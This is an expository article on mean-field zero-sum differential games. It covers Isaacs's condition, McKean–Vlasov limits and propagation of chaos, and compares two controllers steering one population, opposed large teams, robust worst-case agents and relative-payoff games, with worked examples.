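# Mean-field zero-sum differential games with many small agents

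## What are a zero-sum differential game and a mean-field limit?

A mean-field zero-sum differential game models a continuous-time conflict between two opposed sides that involves a very large population of small agents. The typical motivation in *Zero-sum stochastic differential games of generalized McKean-Vlasov type* (Cosso and Pham, 2018) is a pair of infinite groups with conflicting aims, such as a crowd of pursuers and a crowd of evaders. The model combines two theories that developed separately. The theory of zero-sum differential games, in which two opponents steer one system, began with the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit problems at the RAND Corporation and coined the term "differential game" in the early 1950s. Most researchers ignored that work until Isaacs published a book on it in 1965, according to the historical sketch in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum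 Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015). The theory of mean-field limits comes from the study of interacting particles, and describes systems with so many particles that each one is affected by the others only through their overall distribution.

### Two players and one system

The system has a state $x_t$, a point in ordinary space, which moves according to

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = f(t, x_t, u_t, v_t), \qquad 0 \le t \le T.$$

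Player 1 chooses the control $u_t$ and Player 2 the control $v_t$ at each moment. The payoff adds up a running cost $L$ and a terminal cost $g$:

$$J(u,v) = \int_0^T L(t,x_t,u_t,v_t)\,dt + g(x_T).$$

Player 1 tries to minimize $J$ and Player 2 tries to maximize it, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a stochastic game, random shocks also affect the state, so the state equation becomes $dX_t = b(t,X_t,u_t,v_t)\,dt + \sigma(t,X_t,u_t,v_t)\,dW_t$ and $J$ becomes an expected value. Here $W$ is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments over separate time intervals are independent, each with variance equal to the length of its interval.

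A saddle point is a pair $(\hat u,\hat v)$ with

$$J(\hat u, v) \le J(\hat u,\hat v) \le J(u,\hat v) \quad\text{for all } u, v.$$

Neither player can do better by deviating alone. The upper and lower values measure what each side can secure when it has to commit first:

$$V^+ = \inf_u \sup_v J(u,v), \qquad V^- = \sup_v \inf_u J(u,v).$$

In $V^+$ Player 1 commits and Player 2 replies, and in $V^-$ the roles are reversed. Since replying is never worse than committing, $V^- \le V^+$. The game has a value when the two are equal.

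A game with a saddle point always has a value, but a game can have a value without a saddle point, as Mou and Yong (2006) point out in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games by a Hilbert Space Method*. This can happen even when Player 2 has nothing to do. For example, let $dx/dt = u$ with $u$ unrestricted, and let Player 1 minimize the payoff $e^{-x_T}$. The value is 0 because Player 1 can make $x_T$ as large as desired, but no control makes the payoff exactly 0.

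### What each player knows

These definitions do not specify the form of $u$ and $v$, which could be open-loop controls or feedback (closed-loop) strategies. An open-loop control depends on time and on the noise but does not react to the opponent. A feedback strategy gives the action as a function of the current state. Whether the game has a value can depend on this choice.

A counterexample by Rainer Buckdahn, which Pham and Zhang (2012) print in *Two Person Zero-sum Game in Weak Formulation and Path Dependent Bellman-Isaacs Equation*, makes this concrete. Two points move along a line until time $T$. Player 1 steers a pursuer with top speed 2, and Player 2 steers an evader with top speed 1. The evader starts at distance $a$ from the pursuer, with $|a| \le T$, and the payoff is the distance between them at the end:

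$$J(u,v) = \Big| a + \int_0^T v_t\,dt - \int_0^T u_t\,dt \Big|.$$

Suppose both players use open-loop controls. If Player 2 has to announce a plan first, Player 1 replies with $u_t = v_t + a/T$, which respects the speed limit and brings the final distance to zero, so $V^- = 0$. If Player 1 has to announce first, Player 2 can work out where the pursuer will end up and run at full speed directly away from that point. The final distance is then at least $T$, and Player 1 can hold it to $T$ by planning to end where the evader started. So $V^+ = T$ and the game has no value. If each point also carries its own Brownian motion scaled by $\alpha$, the same argument gives $V^- \le \alpha\sqrt{2T}$ and $V^+ \ge T$, so the game still has no value when $\alpha < \sqrt{T/2}$.

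This result is odd, since the pursuer is twice as fast. A pursuer who can see the evader can run towards it, close the distance at a rate of at least 1, and catch it by time $T$. Player 2 achieved the distance $T$ because it knew the pursuer's entire future path.

Feedback strategies would repair this, but they can be discontinuous. For example, the rule "run at full speed towards the evader" jumps from $+2$ to $-2$ as the pursuer passes the evader. Bernhard notes that many games need such rules, and with them the state equation may have no solution, or more than one. A definition of a game in feedback strategies must therefore specify which rules the players may use, because otherwise $\inf\sup$ is undefined.

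The usual way round is the nonanticipative strategy, which Bernhard credits to Roxin, to Elliott and Kalton, and to Varaiya. Such a strategy for Player 1 is a map $S$ that turns every control $v$ of the opponent into a control $S[v]$, under one restriction: if $v$ and $v'$ agree up to time $t$, then $S[v]$ and $S[v']$ agree up to time $t$. Player 1 may react to everything the opponent has done so far and to nothing the opponent will do later. Wendell Fleming and Panagiotis Souganidis built the theory of stochastic games on this device in 1989. They gave one player a nonanticipative strategy and the other an open-loop control:

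$$V^- = \inf_{S} \sup_{v} J(S[v], v), \qquad V^+ = \sup_{R} \inf_{u} J(u, R[u]),$$

where $R$ runs over the nonanticipative strategies of Player 2. At first sight the infimum and supremum have changed places. But in $V^-$ Player 1 now picks a reaction rule, and the rule may use the opponent's action at the present instant, so at each moment it is still Player 2 who moves first.

In the chase, Player 1's reply $u_t = v_t + a/T$ is nonanticipative, so it is still allowed. Player 2's reply used the pursuer's end point, so it is ruled out, and the upper value of the noise-free chase also drops to 0.

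In this setup, the two players hold different kinds of information, and their roles switch between $V^-$ and $V^+$, which makes saddle points awkward to study. Pham and Zhang therefore let both controls depend on the observed path of the state, so that each side plays a kind of feedback. Possamaï, Touzi and Zhang (2018) took the same approach in *Zero-sum path-dependent stochastic differential games in weak formulation*, for games whose coefficients may depend on the whole past of the state. Under some regularity restrictions, they showed that the game has a value whenever Isaacs's condition holds and the associated equation has only one solution.

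### Isaacs's condition

Suppose that the game has reached state $x$ at time $t$, and that both players know what the game is worth from time $t+h$ onwards, for some small $h$. Over the short interval they face an ordinary one-shot game with payoff $h\,L + V(t+h,\, x + h f)$. Expanding $V$ to first order, cancelling $V(t,x)$ and dividing by $h$ gives Isaacs's equation,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_u \max_v H(t,x,\nabla V,u,v) = 0, \qquad V(T,x) = g(x),$$

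with the Hamiltonian $H(t,x,p,u,v) = L(t,x,u,v) + p\cdot f(t,x,u,v)$. The order $\min\max$ corresponds to a Player 2 who sees the opponent's current action, and it yields the upper value. The order $\max\min$ yields the lower value. Since $V$ often has kinks where it has no gradient, "solution" here means viscosity solution, a generalised notion due to Crandall and Lions that copes with kinks and still singles out one function under standard assumptions.

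Isaacs's condition is the requirement that the two orders agree for every $t$, $x$ and $p$:

$$\min_u\max_v H(t,x,p,u,v) = \max_v\min_u H(t,x,p,u,v).$$

Both values then solve the same equation, so they are equal if its solution is unique. For stochastic games the Hamiltonian gains a term $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top A)$, where $A$ stands for the second derivatives of $V$, and the condition must also hold for every $A$.

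The chase satisfies Isaacs's condition. Let $x$ be the distance from pursuer to evader, so that $dx/dt = v - u$ and $H = p(v-u)$. Player 2 contributes $+|p|$ and Player 1 contributes $-2|p|$. Neither choice affects the other's term, so the total is $-|p|$ whether the minimum or the maximum is taken first. Bernhard observes that pursuit games with separate dynamics for the two sides satisfy the condition automatically. The chase still had no value when both sides used open-loop controls, because the condition removes the advantage of seeing the opponent's present action but not the advantage of knowing the opponent's future actions.

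*Mixed Strategies for Deterministic Differential Games* (Fleming and Hernández–Hernández, 2017) gives an example in which $\min_u\max_v H$ and $\max_v\min_u H$ differ. Each player can choose only $-1$ or $1$, the state moves by $dx/dt = uv$, and there is no running cost. Then $H = p\,u\,v$, so $\min_u\max_v H = |p|$ while $\max_v\min_u H = -|p|$, because the player who sees the other's choice controls the sign of $uv$. If the payoff is the final state $x_T$ and the game starts at $x$, the upper value is $x+T$ and the lower value is $x-T$.

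Randomising closes the gap between the upper and lower values. If each player tosses a fair coin to choose an action, the average of $uv$ is zero whatever the other does, so the game is worth $x$. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2014) proved a general version in *Value in Mixed Strategies for Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games Without Isaacs Condition*. They divide time into short intervals, and on each one both players draw fresh random numbers that the opponent sees only when the interval is over. As the intervals shrink, the upper and lower values converge to the same function. The proof works because the players now choose probability distributions over actions, and the averaged Hamiltonian is linear in each distribution separately. A classical minimax theorem then shows that taking the minimum or the maximum first gives the same result.

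### From many agents to one distribution

In that construction the coin tosses average out along the time axis. The mean-field limit relies on a similar averaging across a population. Take $N$ agents whose states are numbers $X^1,\dots,X^N$, let $m^N_t = \frac1N\sum_j X^j_t$ be their empirical mean, and suppose that

$$dX^i_t = \big(a X^i_t + c\, m^N_t\big)dt + \sigma\, dW^i_t, \qquad i=1,\dots,N,$$

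with a separate, independent Brownian motion $W^i$ for each agent. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the crowd pulls on an individual. Adding the $N$ equations and dividing by $N$ gives

$$dm^N_t = (a+c)\,m^N_t\,dt + \sigma\, d\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N W^i_t\Big).$$

The sum of $N$ independent Brownian motions has variance $Nt$ at time $t$, so their average has variance $t/N$. If $a+c=0$, $\sigma = 1$ and all agents start at the same point, the standard deviation of the mean at time 1 is 0.1 with a hundred agents and 0.01 with ten thousand. As $N \to \infty$, the noise term vanishes by the law of large numbers, and the mean follows the deterministic equation $dm/dt = (a+c)m$.

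A single agent in the infinite crowd therefore obeys $dX_t = (aX_t + c\,\mathbb E[X_t])\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$. When the drift depends on the entire distribution of states, the same reasoning leads to

$$dX_t = b(t, X_t, \mu_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t, \qquad \mu_t = \text{the distribution of } X_t.$$

This is the McKean–Vlasov equation, whose coefficients depend on the probability distribution of its own solution. According to *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos*, Henry McKean began studying such limits for diffusions in 1966, building on Mark Kac's ideas.

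Propagation of chaos, Kac's name for the phenomenon, means that if the agents start out independent ("chaotic"), then any fixed handful of them remain nearly independent at later times, each distributed as $\mu_t$, even though all of them interact. The standard proof pairs every real agent with an imaginary one. Let $\bar X^i$ solve the limiting equation with the same starting point and the same Brownian motion as $X^i$. In the linear example, the noise cancels in the difference $D^i = X^i - \bar X^i$, and what remains is

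$$\frac{dD^i_t}{dt} = a D^i_t + c\,(m^N_t - m_t).$$

Only the error in the mean feeds this difference, and that error has mean square of order $1/N$. Lim and Teoh (2025), in *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos*, state the bound for a wider class, in which the drift averages a pairwise interaction and the coefficients have bounded slopes:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{t\le T}|X^i_t - \bar X^i_t|^2\Big] \le \frac{C}{N}.$$

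The constant $C$ depends on the coefficients and on the horizon $T$ but not on $N$.

All this requires the shocks to be private to each agent. Suppose instead that every agent's equation also contains a term $\sigma_0\,dB_t$, with the same Brownian motion $B$ for all agents. Averaging over agents does not remove this term, so the limiting mean satisfies $dm_t = (a+c)m_t\,dt + \sigma_0\,dB_t$ and stays random however large the population is. With this common noise, $\mu_t$ in the McKean–Vlasov equation becomes the distribution of $X_t$ conditional on the path of $B$, and the agents are independent only conditional on that path.

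To say that one distribution is close to another, the theory uses the Wasserstein distance. Picture $\mu$ and $\nu$ as two heaps of sand of equal mass. The distance is the least effort that reshapes the first heap into the second, where effort is the root-mean-square distance that the grains travel:

$$\mathcal W_2(\mu,\nu) = \inf\Big\{ \big(\mathbb E|X-Y|^2\big)^{1/2} : X \text{ has distribution } \mu,\ Y \text{ has distribution } \nu \Big\}.$$

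The Wasserstein-2 distance between two single points is the ordinary distance between them. Pairing the real and imaginary agents is one way to transport one distribution to the other, so the bound above also shows that the distribution of $X^i_t$ is within $\sqrt{C/N}$ of $\mu_t$. If one agent out of $N$ jumps a distance $d$, the distribution of the crowd moves by at most $d/\sqrt N$.

The $1/N$ rate for the squared error relies on interactions through averages. When the interactions depend on the distribution in a more general way, the error in Lim and Teoh's estimate includes the Wasserstein distance between $N$ random samples and the distribution they were drawn from. That distance still tends to zero, but it is not guaranteed to do so as fast.

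### Selfish agents and a single planner

So far the agents have followed a fixed rule. Once they choose their own controls, it matters who is optimising. Let agent $i$ control its drift, $dX^i_t = \alpha^i_t\,dt + \sigma\,dW^i_t$ with $X^i_0 = 0$, and let it pay

$$\mathbb E\Big[\int_0^T \tfrac12(\alpha^i_t)^2\,dt + c\, m^N_T\Big], \qquad c>0.$$

One can read $X^i$ as a firm's accumulated pollution relative to its usual level. Cutting it is costly, and everybody suffers from the average.

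A selfish firm's own cut lowers the average by only $1/N$ as much, so the firm chooses $\alpha^i = -c/N$. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. As $N$ grows, both the effort and its benefit shrink to zero. A planner who sets one rule for all the firms chooses $\alpha = -c$ instead, and the cost per firm falls to $-\tfrac12c^2T$. The gap between the two choices does not shrink as $N$ grows. With $c=T=1$ and a hundred firms, each selfish firm cuts by 0.01, while the planner would order a cut of 1.

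The limit of the selfish problem is a mean-field game, and the limit of the planner's problem is mean-field control, also called control of McKean–Vlasov dynamics. *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle, 2012) traces the difference to the order in which one optimises and passes to the infinite population. For a mean-field game, one fixes a flow of distributions $(\mu_t)$, solves the control problem of a single agent who takes the flow as given, and then looks for a flow that the optimally behaving agent reproduces. In mean-field control, one passes to the infinite population first and optimises afterwards, so every change of the rule also changes $\mu_t$. In the example, an agent who takes the flow as given gains nothing from effort, so $\alpha=0$ is the mean-field equilibrium.

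Two groups independently developed mean-field games in the mid-2000s. In *Large population stochastic dynamic games* (2006), Huang, Malhamé and Caines called the matching step the "Nash certainty equivalence principle". It requires the prescribed control laws to produce the mass behaviour that the agents assumed when they adopted them. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions published their version in 2006 and 2007 and gave the field its name.

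Carmona and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, a solution of the mean-field game is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the game with $N$ agents. If everyone uses the limiting rule, no single agent can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by deviating, and $\varepsilon$ tends to zero as $N$ grows. In 2012 they described the converse question, whether the equilibria of the $N$-agent games converge to a mean-field solution, as "widely open". Lacker (2014) settled much of it in *A General Characterization of the Mean Field Limit for Stochastic Differential Games*, which shows that every limit of approximate equilibria solves the mean-field game in a weak sense and that every such weak solution arises as a limit. The weak sense matters because the limiting distribution can stay random even without common noise. The law of large numbers rules this out when agents follow a fixed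 rule, but not when they optimise against one another.

A mean-field game is not zero-sum, since each agent has its own objective and all of them may lose together. Mean-field control is closer to the setting of Isaacs, because a single planner controls the distribution $\mu_t$. If two planners with opposite objectives both control $\mu_t$, they play a zero-sum differential game whose state is that distribution.

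## Who plays against whom when there are many small agents?

The most direct way to combine Isaacs's theory with the mean-field limit is to have two planners steer one crowd. Researchers also use "zero-sum" and "mean field" to describe games between two separate crowds, games in which each agent guards against a hypothetical adversary, and games in which every agent plays for itself and the payoffs happen to sum to zero. These games differ in who may change strategy, which determines what counts as a solution.

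### Two controllers and one population

Carmona, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Linear-Quadratic Zero-Sum Mean-Field Type Games*, let two players act on the same $N$ agents. The game is linear-quadratic, which means that the state equation is linear and the payoff is quadratic. Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ At each step Player 1 assigns a control $u^i_t$ to agent $i$, Player 2 assigns it a control $v^i_t$, and the agent's state moves according to

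$$x^i_{t+1} = A x^i_t + \bar A\,\bar x_t + B_1 u^i_t + \bar B_1 \bar u_t + B_2 v^i_t + \bar B_2 \bar v_t + \varepsilon^i_{t+1} + \varepsilon^0_{t+1}.$$

Here $\bar x_t$, $\bar u_t$ and $\bar v_t$ are averages over the $N$ agents, and the fixed matrices $\bar A$, $\bar B_1$ and $\bar B_2$ set how strongly these averages affect each agent. The shock $\varepsilon^i$ affects only agent $i$, while the common noise $\varepsilon^0$ affects all agents. For example, suppose two rival campaigns send messages to the same voters. Then $x^i$ is a voter's opinion, $\bar A$ measures how much voters imitate each other, and $\varepsilon^0$ is news that reaches everybody.

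The payoff is an average over the agents, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$J^N(u,v) = \mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(x^{i\top}_t Q x^i_t + u^{i\top}_t R_1 u^i_t - v^{i\top}_t R_2 v^i_t\big) + \bar x_t^\top\bar Q\,\bar x_t + \bar u_t^\top\bar R_1\bar u_t - \bar v_t^\top\bar R_2\bar v_t\Big].$$

Carmona and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of each agent's distance from the average. Player 1 minimises $J^N$ and Player 2 maximises it. The matrices $R_j$ and $R_j+\bar R_j$ are positive definite, so each player is penalised for its own effort. The model has $2N$ controls but only two players, because the agents choose nothing.

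As $N\to\infty$ the private shocks average out, and one representative agent is enough to describe the population:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + \bar A\,\bar x_t + B_1 u_t + \bar B_1\bar u_t + B_2 v_t + \bar B_2\bar v_t + \varepsilon^1_{t+1} + \varepsilon^0_{t+1}, \qquad \bar x_t = \mathbb E[x_t \mid \varepsilon^0_0,\dots,\varepsilon^0_t],$$

with $\varepsilon^1$ for the agent's private shock and with $\bar u_t$ and $\bar v_t$ defined in the same way as $\bar x_t$. This is a McKean–Vlasov equation in discrete time.

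The solution concept is a saddle point. The paper's 2020 preprint required only a pair of controls whose payoff equals $\inf_u\sup_v J$, which is a weaker condition. In Fleming and Hernández–Hernández's game $dx/dt = uv$, the constant choice $u=v=1$ attains the upper value, but Player 1 would do better by switching to $-1$. The published version requires a saddle point and gives admissibility as the reason. A pair of controls is admissible only if the expected discounted sum of $|x_t|^2$ is finite, so one player's choice can make the other's inadmissible. This cannot happen when $\gamma\|A\|^2$ and $\gamma\|A+\bar A\|^2$ are both below 1.

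*Krasovskii-Subbotin approach to mean field type differential games* (Averboukh, 2018) studies a continuous-time game without noise. Every agent follows $dx/dt = b(t,x,m_t,u,v)$, where $m_t$ is the distribution of all agents, and the payoff is $g(m_T)$. Both players observe $m_t$. A strategy for Player 1 assigns a control to every position based on the time and the distribution, so agents in different places may receive different controls. For the upper value, Player 1 announces a strategy and uses it to update the controls at finitely many times, while Player 2 can act freely between updates. The roles are reversed for the lower value.

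### Two opposed teams

*Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams* (Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras, 2023) studies a game between two teams of many agents, with the Red team as Player 1 and the Blue team as Player 2. Time is discrete and each agent has finitely many possible states. An agent's chance of moving from one state to another depends on its own state and action and on the empirical distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ of the Blue and Red teams. The Blue team tries to maximize the sum over time of a common reward $r_t(\mu_t,\nu_t)$, and the Red team tries to minimize it. Each agent sees its own state and both distributions, but not the states of other individuals. Members of the same team may follow different strategies.

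Guan and colleagues give a small example on a graph with two nodes, in which Blue wants as many of its agents as possible at node 2. A Blue agent that tries to leave node 1 succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1 + \rho\,\mu(1) - (1-\rho)\,\nu(1)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is Blue's share of all agents and $\mu(1)$ and $\nu(1)$ are the fractions of each team at node 1. Suppose there are two Blue agents, both at node 1, and one Red agent at each node. The probability is then 0.625. If both Blue agents try to leave, the fraction of Blue at node 2 becomes 0, ½ or 1 with probabilities 0.14, 0.47 and 0.39. With infinitely many agents in the same proportions, exactly 62.5% of Blue would arrive.

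The limiting game assumes that all members of a team use the same strategy, so the two distributions evolve without randomness and the game is between two fictitious coordinators. Each coordinator sees $\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$ and gives its team a rule that maps an agent's state to action probabilities. Because states and actions are discrete, a saddle point may not exist, so Guan and colleagues work with the upper and lower values. A Blue strategy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if it guarantees the lower value up to $\varepsilon$ against every Red team strategy, including those in which Red agents follow different rules.

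In the linear-quadratic case the team game is a special case of the game with two controllers, as Carmona and colleagues point out. Take two teams of $N$ agents and stack the state of the $i$-th member of team 1 on that of the $i$-th member of team 2, so that $x^i = (x^i_1, x^i_2)$. Then choose

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & 0\\ 0 & A_2\end{pmatrix},\quad B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} B_{11}\\ 0\end{pmatrix},\quad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ B_{22}\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar A = \begin{pmatrix}\bar A_{11} & \bar A_{12}\\ \bar A_{21} & \bar A_{22}\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar B_1 = \begin{pmatrix}\bar B_{11}\\ \bar B_{21}\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar B_2 = \begin{pmatrix}\bar B_{12}\\ \bar B_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

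Multiplying out gives one equation for each team:

$$\begin{aligned}
x^i_{1,t+1} &= A_1x^i_{1,t} + B_{11}u^i_t + \bar A_{11}\bar x_{1,t} + \bar A_{12}\bar x_{2,t} + \bar B_{11}\bar u_t + \bar B_{12}\bar v_t + \text{noise},\\
x^i_{2,t+1} &= A_2x^i_{2,t} + B_{22}v^i_t + \bar A_{21}\bar x_{1,t} + \bar A_{22}\bar x_{2,t} + \bar B_{21}\bar u_t + \bar B_{22}\bar v_t + \text{noise}.
\end{aligned}$$

Because of the zero blocks, Player 1 gives orders only to team 1 and Player 2 only to team 2. The teams affect each other through averages alone, so it makes no difference which member of team 1 shares a number with which member of team 2. For the same reason the matrix $Q$ in the payoff has to be block diagonal. An off-diagonal block would make the payoff depend on the numbering. Any conflict between the teams has to enter through the averages, that is, through $\bar Q$. For example, with $Q=0$ and

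$$\bar Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & -I\\ -I & I\end{pmatrix}$$

the state part of the payoff is $|\bar x_1-\bar x_2|^2$, the squared distance between the centres of the two crowds. Team 1 then consists of pursuers and team 2 of evaders.

Other papers use similar reductions outside the zero-sum setting. *Linear-quadratic stochastic nonzero-sum differential games between graphon teams* (Xu, Gou and Huang, 2025) works in continuous time and lets some pairs of agents interact more strongly than others. It too stacks the two populations into one state and obtains a game between two players. *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2025) allows any finite number of teams, each with a central player who may also pick the team's policy at random. It splits the common noise into a part that affects everyone and a part that affects a single team. It presents the model with finitely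 many agents only as motivation and does not prove that it converges to the limit.

### Each agent against a worst case

The opponent can also be imaginary. Huang and Huang (2017), in *Robust Mean Field Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games with Unknown $L^2$-Disturbance*, consider agents who do not fully know their own dynamics. An unknown function of time $w$, such as a tax or an interest rate, acts on all of them:

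$$dx_i = (Ax_i + Bu_i + G\,m^N + w)\,dt + D\,dW_i, \qquad m^N = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N x_j.$$

Agent $i$ wants to stay close to a target that depends on the crowd. With $|z|_Q^2 = z^\top Qz$, its cost is

$$J_i = \mathbb E\Big[\int_0^T\big(|x_i - \Gamma m^N - \eta|_Q^2 + u_i^\top Ru_i - \lambda|w|^2\big)dt + x_i(T)^\top Hx_i(T)\Big].$$

The agent cannot evaluate this cost without knowing $w$, so it minimises the worst case, $\sup_w J_i$. The term $-\lambda|w|^2$ (Huang and Huang write $1/\gamma$ for $\lambda$) penalises the imaginary adversary for large disturbances. The adversary must also choose $w$ as a fixed function of time, because Huang and Huang consider it too pessimistic to assume an opponent who reacts to the agent's private shocks.

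The solution concept for $N$ agents is a robust $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium: no agent can lower its own worst-case cost by more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its control alone. In the limit, the agent takes the average control $\bar u$ of the crowd as given and solves

$$\min_{u_i}\max_w \bar J_i(u_i,w) \quad\text{with}\quad dx_i = (Ax_i+Bu_i+Gm_i+w)\,dt + D\,dW_i,\quad \frac{dm_i}{dt} = (A+G)m_i + B\bar u + w,$$

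where $\bar J_i$ is the cost $J_i$ with $m_i$ in place of $m^N$. The average of the controls that solve this problem must then reproduce $\bar u$. Unlike in an ordinary mean-field game, the path of the mean is not fixed in advance, because $w$, like common noise, does not average out. The mean carries the index $i$ because agents with different starting points may fear different disturbances. So there need not be one adversary whom all the agents face, and the agents are not playing a zero-sum game with one another. Each one solves a private zero-sum game against an opponent who exists only in its calculations.

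The adversary controls different things in different papers. In the robust mean-field equilibrium of *On the Solvability of Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* (2014), the adversary chooses a disturbance. The agent's control must be optimal against the worst disturbance, and the agent's expected state must equal the assumed mean. In *Robust mean-field games under entropy-based uncertainty* (2026), the adversary, called Nature, makes bad scenarios more probable, and the mean field is the distribution of states under Nature's probabilities. If all agents share one cost, as in *Robust mean field control* (2026), the problem is again a contest over one population between two decision makers, a planner and Nature.

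The agents can also be required to agree about the worst case. *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance* (Du, Liang and Wu, 2026) studies investors who know only an interval for each asset's expected return and volatilities. In its equilibrium, the values assumed for an asset must be the worst ones for every investor who trades it. The paper holds these values fixed when testing whether an investor gains by deviating, whereas Huang and Huang let the adversary respond to the deviation.

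### Every agent for itself

The investors of Du and colleagues also compare their wealth with the average wealth of all investors. Such comparisons easily lead to payoffs that sum to zero, and it is tempting to treat the result as a zero-sum game in the sense of Isaacs. The following example is an illustration of why that is a mistake. Let each of $N$ agents choose $x_i$ so as to maximise

$$J_i = f(x_i) - \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N f(x_j).$$

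The payoffs sum to zero whatever the agents do. But

$$J_i = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)f(x_i) - \frac1N\sum_{j\ne i}f(x_j),$$

and agent $i$ has no influence on the second term. Its best response is to maximise $f(x_i)$, whatever the others choose, exactly as if the comparison were absent. Agents who band together gain nothing from it either, because a coalition also does best when each of its members maximises $f$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium in which $N$ people solve $N$ separate problems. The model contains no two sides between which one could look for a saddle point.

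In the limit, this conclusion no longer requires that $f$ depend on $x_i$ alone. Suppose an agent's payoff is $F(x,\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of everyone's choices. Subtracting the population average $\int F(y,\mu)\,\mu(dy)$ makes the payoffs average to zero. Each agent in a mean-field game takes $\mu$ as given, so the subtracted average is a constant for that agent and its best responses stay the same. The subtraction therefore turns any mean-field game into a zero-sum game with the same equilibria.

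With finitely many agents who affect each other, the subtraction matters. *On the relation between Sion's minimax theorem and existence of Nash equilibrium* (2018) gives an example of four firms that sell the same good, each maximising its own profit minus the average profit of the other three. This objective is $\tfrac43$ times the difference between the firm's profit and the average of all four, so it is the payoff $J_i$ up to a constant factor. Let the price be $a$ minus total output, let every firm have the same unit cost, and choose units in which $a$ exceeds that cost by 1. Firms that maximise plain profit each produce 0.2, and the price stays 0.2 above cost. Firms that maximise relative profit each produce 0.25, and the price falls to cost. When outputs are equal, a slightly lower price hurts all four firms equally, so a firm that produces a little more loses nothing in relative terms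 from the lower price, and firms expand output until the price equals cost. With $N$ firms the plain-profit margin is $1/(N+1)$, so the difference between the two games disappears as $N$ grows.

With two players, comparing payoffs creates a real conflict. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) shows that taking payoff differences in a symmetric two-player game always gives a symmetric zero-sum game, and that every symmetric zero-sum game arises this way. With more than two players, the zero-sum property alone restricts a game very little. *On zero-sum game formulation of non zero-sum game* (2018) makes a non-zero-sum $n$-player game zero-sum by adding a player who pays the others virtual subsidies.

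Relative performance can still matter in a large population when agents are averse to risk, although the game is then no longer zero-sum. In *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria* (2017), investor $i$ maximises the expected value of $-\exp(-(X_i-\theta\bar X)/\delta)$, where $X_i$ is final wealth, $\bar X$ is the average over the $n$ investors, $\theta$ measures how much the comparison matters and $\delta$ is risk tolerance. If the investor's asset has expected return $r$, private volatility $\nu$ and common volatility $\sigma$, the formulas in the paper imply that the amount invested is

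$$\pi = \frac{\delta r + \theta\sigma s}{(\sigma^2+\nu^2)(1-\theta/n)},$$

where $s$ is $1/n$ times the sum of the other investors' exposures to the common noise. Without common noise, $\theta$ enters only through the factor $1-\theta/n$, which tends to 1. With common noise, the investor copies part of the crowd's exposure in order not to fall behind when everyone else gains.

### One agent or a whole side

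The argument about subtracting a constant works because a single agent barely moves the mean field, just as a selfish firm's own cut barely changed the average pollution, but a whole side can move it. In the model of Carmona and colleagues, if Player 1 changes the control of every agent by $d$ at some step, the mean state at the next step changes by $(B_1+\bar B_1)d$, however large $N$ is. Changing one agent's control has only $1/N$ of that effect. In a large population, this is far smaller than the fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt N$ that private shocks cause, so nobody would notice it.

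*Linear-quadratic mean field games with Volterra dynamics* (2026) shows that when one player deviates, all the others remain close to their equilibrium paths, so they do not amplify a small deviation. This holds for the paper's class of games, in which the state may depend on the past.

For this reason the usual test of a mean-field game, whether a single agent can gain by deviating, is too weak for teams. Suppose the two-node game has many Blue agents, all at node 1 and all staying there, and Red is again split evenly between the nodes. One Blue agent who tries to leave raises the expected fraction of Blue at node 2 by only $0.625/N_1$, where $N_1$ is the size of the Blue team. So for one step, staying put is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with a tiny $\varepsilon$. But if the whole team tried to leave, an expected 62.5% of it would reach node 2.

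The same failure can occur in a team of two. Subramanian, Kumar and Mahajan (2023), in *Mean-field games among teams*, give an example in which a pair of players faces a third. When the third player chooses option I, each member of the pair receives 3 if they play top and left, 1 if they play bottom and right, and 0 otherwise. At bottom and right, neither member gains by switching alone, but both gain by switching together. The game has four pure-strategy Nash equilibria, but only two remain equilibria when teammates can deviate together, and the paper calls these Team-Nash equilibria. In its model with large teams, all members of a team must use the same strategy, even when the team deviates, whereas Guan and colleagues also protect a team against opponents who do not act alike.

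Guan and colleagues note that agents in a mean-field game can compute the path of the mean field in advance, so each one then needs to observe only its own state. An opposing team can deviate jointly and push the mean field onto a different path, so a good team strategy has to depend on the distributions as they change.

| Game | Who chooses | Who may deviate | What they observe | What counts as a solution |
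|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers, one population | Two players, each with a control for every agent | Either player, for all agents at once | The agents' states and their mean or distribution | A saddle point |
| Two opposed teams | The agents of each team, for a common payoff | A whole team | Each agent: its own state and both teams' distributions | A saddle point between the teams; if there is none, strategies that secure the upper or lower value up to $\varepsilon$ |
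| Each agent against a worst case | Each agent; an imagined adversary picks the disturbance | One agent, and its adversary in reply | Its own state, but not the disturbance | A robust $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium; in the limit, a min-max response that reproduces the assumed crowd |
| Every agent for itself | Each agent, for its own payoff | One agent | Its own state | A Nash equilibrium |

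## How is the game solved when its state is a whole distribution?

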